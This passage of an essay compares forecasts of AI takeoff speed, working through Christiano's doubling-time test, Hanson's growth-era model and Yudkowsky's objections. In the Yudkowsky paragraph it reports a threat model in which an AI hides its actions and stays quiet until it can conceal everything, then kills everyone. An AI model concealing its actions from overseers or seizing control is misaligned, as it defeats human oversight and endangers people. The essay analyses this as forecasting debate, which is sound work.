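Christiano's 2018 test of slow takeoff is easier to check. Takeoff counts as slow if world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one year. As AI Impacts records the test, output must also double over eight years before it first doubles in two.

A doubling in eight years requires growth of about 9% a year, and a doubling in four years about 19%. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook Update, July 2026* (2026) projected growth of 3.0% for 2026 and 3.4% for 2027. At 3%, output doubles in 23 years. Growth would have to be about six times as fast to meet Christiano's first condition, a doubling in four years. An economy that doubled every two weeks would grow 67-million-fold in a year. Christiano's prediction is therefore also "not yet testable".

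Whether this prediction comes true depends on how fast AI's own output grows. In the discussion of *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, Christiano gave an example in which AI can replace people perfectly and people produce 100 units a year. If AI's output triples annually, it grows from 1.2 units to 100 over four years and then to 300 in the fifth. Total output goes from about 101 to 200 in those four years, and to 400 in the next. With a little ordinary growth in what people produce, the four-year doubling comes before the one-year doubling. If AI's output grows tenfold a year instead, total output rises only from 100 to 112.5 over four years, then doubles to 225 in the next.

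The dividing line is therefore close to tripling every year. If the anonymous reports of revenue are right, OpenAI and Anthropic together have grown faster than that in 2026. But revenue is a poor measure of output, and companies rarely keep growing so fast. Christiano also expected AI to make people more productive before it replaced them, which would raise total output earlier and favour a slow takeoff. He still raised his probability of a fast takeoff from 30% to between 40 and 50%, with most of it on cases near the dividing line.

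In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Yudkowsky objected to picturing a fast takeoff as a leap in growth from 3% a year to 3,000%. He expected growth to stay at about 5% until an AI killed everyone within seconds. He argued that people could already design a vaccine in a day and that bureaucracy caused the rest of the wait, so an AI that sped up the design would change little. He also doubted that an AI with 95% of the necessary technology would have even 10% of the effect. An AI that could hide only 95% of what it did would stay quiet, but could act once it was able to hide everything.

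Hanson's scenario can count as a fast takeoff by Christiano's definition. If the economy's doubling time falls from 15 years to Hanson's final figure of 2.3 weeks, in a transition as gradual as the Industrial Revolution, output grows by roughly 5%, 6%, 8% and 21% in the four years before the first annual doubling. That totals 45%, short of the doubling a slow takeoff requires. If the final doubling time is three months instead, the same calculation gives a slow takeoff. So the gradualists agree that change will involve the whole economy, but not necessarily on how many years of warning it will give.

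### What falls with the dates?

Hanson used four main premises when he argued that human-level AI was far away. The table shows what else depends on them.

| Premise | Claims that lose support if it is wrong | Claims that don't need it |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers can judge how far their fields have come | Late arrival, emulation first, the advice to wait | Growth eras, falling wages, the four-year doubling |
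| Intelligence consists of many tools | Late arrival, development spread over many firms, a gradual loss of jobs | Growth eras, falling wages |
| This AI boom resembles earlier ones | Late arrival, an early crash | Growth eras, falling wages, the four-year doubling |
| The outside view is the best guide | Late arrival, decades of small economic effects, growth eras | Falling wages |

The expert survey matters least to these predictions. Hanson wrote in his IEEE Spectrum article that his growth forecast didn't depend on how quickly anyone achieved machine intelligence. The forecast requires only machines that can do most important mental tasks as well as people. If they arrive in 2040 rather than 2300, the same consequences start sooner.

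The many-tools theory matters more, because Hanson used it to argue that no single team could discover the key to intelligence and leave everyone behind. If one general method is enough, that argument is weaker, though his separate argument that information leaks between developers still stands. The growth and wage models don't depend on how a machine works, but a general method would make wages fall more abruptly, because machines would become competitive in many jobs at once. Christiano's prediction doesn't require many tools either, but it does require AI that is useful before it is as capable as a person.

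*Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes Hanson as writing that fears of machines soon taking all the jobs had returned about every thirty years since the 1930s and had been wrong each time. The machines in those earlier booms couldn't do most human work, but the claims about growth and wages assume machines that can. A failed boom in 1973 is therefore evidence about when such machines will arrive, but it is almost no evidence about their effects.

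The outside view is the premise that the growth-era model shares most directly with the failed dates. Both extend a past pattern without explaining why it should continue. The survey is the weaker use because it extrapolated from people's impressions of progress, while the growth-era model uses estimates of output. The growth-era model suggested a new era between 2067 and 2120, much earlier than the survey's implied range for human-level AI of 2192 to 2392. Hanson could reconcile the two by having emulations start the new era, but anyone taking the outside view still has to decide which past cases are relevant.

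### Can past eras tell us about a new kind of mind?

Critics think the growth-era model gives very weak evidence. It is based on only two speed-ups if we leave out the growth of animal brains, which isn't a measure of economic output. The earliest data are also poor. Hanson's starting point is a genetic estimate of about ten thousand people two million years ago. The output figures for early periods mostly come from population estimates and an assumption that people lived near subsistence.

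Other curves can fit such data. Open Philanthropy describes growth as one continuous acceleration, in which a larger economy doubles faster. Ben Garfinkel concluded in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* that there is less reason to expect explosive growth than people might suppose. In the discussion of his essay, a researcher who had built a rival growth model conceded that the data are so bad that sophisticated mathematics may give no more insight than a loose verbal debate. The blog post *A note on historical economic growth* calls Hanson's extrapolation a reasonable best guess but says there is no strong reason to expect eras to follow a regular pattern.

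*Contra Hanson on AI Risk* makes a more basic objection, using the example of a 100-megaton bomb dropped on New York. To find out whether it would kill everyone on Earth, a forecaster would study the explosion. The fact that past economic transitions took centuries would be irrelevant, but the forecaster has to understand how bombs work to know that. The critic thinks forecasters likewise have to understand AI to know whether the economic trend applies, and that a machine much more intelligent than any human is more like the bomb than the steam engine.

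Hanson replied in the comments that the critic called his use of historical trends arbitrary but offered no other basis for estimating rates, only an appeal to uncertainty. He found it hard to take seriously a scenario that needs several unlikely assumptions and has only logical possibility in its favour. He had taken the same position in 2008, when he preferred models that many economists had tested to new theories that nobody had tested. The critic answered that designs able to plan effectively for almost any goal probably exist and are probably simple, and asked why the path to the first one should be long, which is a reason to expect a short path but doesn't provide a way to estimate the rate.

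Hanson is right that uncertainty about a trend doesn't make its opposite likely, but his own theory of growth gives a very different rate from the one he extrapolated from past eras. With conservative assumptions, replacing workers with machines makes output double every 18 months, over thirty times as long as the 2.3 weeks he got from history. If technology also improves with experience, the doubling time becomes extremely sensitive to the weight the model gives people. Reducing that weight from 0.25 to 0.241 cuts the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months, and at 0.24 steady growth is no longer possible. The theory and the history agree only that growth would be much faster than today's, so that conclusion deserves far more confidence than any particular doubling time.

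Neither method answers Yudkowsky, because both assume an economy in which no single machine can take what it wants. Past eras spread through populations of people who could learn from, trade with or conquer one another, and Hanson's growth model assumes competing owners who respect each other's property. Someone who doubts that no machine could take what it wants has no reason to be reassured by these forecasts, whenever human-level AI arrives.
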